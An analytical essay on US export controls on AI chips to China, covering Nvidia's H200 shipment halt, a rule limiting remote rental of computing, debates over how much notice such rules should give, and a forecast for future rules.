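
The threat of further sanctions reduced exports to Russia, even of goods that were still legal to sell there. The effect may differ for AI chips. The value of Chinese customers gives sellers a reason to keep exporting, but other buyers want the same chips. That makes sellers more likely to withdraw, because they lose little by refusing a risky Chinese order if they can easily sell the chips elsewhere.

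Nvidia's halt in November will help test this. If Nvidia resumes shipments soon after Beijing approves large imports, the Chinese limits probably explain the halt. If the chips in Hong Kong sell out, American licences remain available and Nvidia still refuses to ship more, it has probably withdrawn for fear of future restrictions. It might also prefer to make newer chips, but that explanation is less likely if it still offers the H200 to customers elsewhere.

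Tao quotes an analyst who said that Chinese companies that had planned to run models on H200s would need to revise their plans because of the halt, and that a long halt could speed up the switch to Chinese chips.

### Rented computing cannot be stored

A company that rents computing can train a model before the deadline and keep it, but it can't save this month's computing for next year, just as Huawei could not stockpile Google's services.

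Chinese companies could do some training early during the 90 days given to data centres that already serve them, but fitting a year's training into that period would take about four times as many chips. A company could rent the extra chips only if data centres had them to spare, and it would still need enough data and model designs that were ready to train.

Chinese companies will therefore probably rent more foreign computing power before mid-February 2027 than after it, unless the bureau grants most data centres a licence. The effect on the gap between American and Chinese models will probably appear later, because companies can still release models they trained in advance. According to Tao, CNBC reported that tighter access to Nvidia chips could help widen this gap through 2027. If the bureau refuses most licences but Chinese companies keep training equally large models, the rule will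 have mattered less than it seemed to, because the companies must have had enough chips at home, found other suppliers or become much more efficient.

### How much notice governments should give

American law allows the Bureau of Industry and Security to impose export controls without prior notice or public comment. The November rule took effect on publication, and the public may comment until January. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to keep companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting chips abroad. A long notice period would have given them more time to do that.

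Industry lawyers emphasise the risks of a complex rule taking effect so quickly. Morrison Foerster advises data centre operators to check whether sites that share work count as one, and urges companies to consider commenting on the threshold. It also calls some of the bureau's claims about the legality of past arrangements "contestable". An analyst quoted by Yicai Global said the changes could make it harder for Chinese chip designers to predict production schedules. China's commerce ministry objected that the rule disrupts the global chip supply chain.

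Consulting industry on a draft rule would probably catch some mistakes, but it also warns the target. Two months before the rule appeared, Tom's Hardware reported that officials might show industry a draft. Officials could consult a few companies in secret, but smaller companies would have no say, and leaks would still be likely.

Economic research supports parts of both positions. The studies of tariff deadlines show that buyers respond to a known date even when the threat is weak, which is a reason not to announce one. Egorov and colleagues' study of Russia suggests that uncertainty about future rules can also stop trade that the government means to leave legal. This is a drawback for a government that wants to restrict only certain chips, but it may be an advantage for one that wants to weaken the target as much as possible.

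A savings clause for goods in transit exempts far fewer goods than one for goods in production. If China were receiving 25,000 to 50,000 RTX PRO 5500 cards a month and each took a week to arrive, a transit clause would let through about 6,000 to 12,000. A clause covering four months of production could let through 100,000 to 200,000. A transit clause means ships don't have to turn back, as the one carrying General Motors' magnets did, but it still gives buyers little time to add to their stocks.

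The government can also consult without setting a date, or publish a short rule immediately and refine it later. The second approach has drawbacks too, because each promised revision gives buyers notice of another restriction, as the May 2020 rule did for Huawei.

The past rounds suggest that the next American rule on finished AI chips will take effect within a week of its announcement, with at most a savings clause for goods already in transit. A rule that gave exporters a month or more, and did not later shorten that period, would count against this prediction. The prediction is less certain for memory and chipmaking equipment, because the December 2024 controls gave exporters four weeks to comply.
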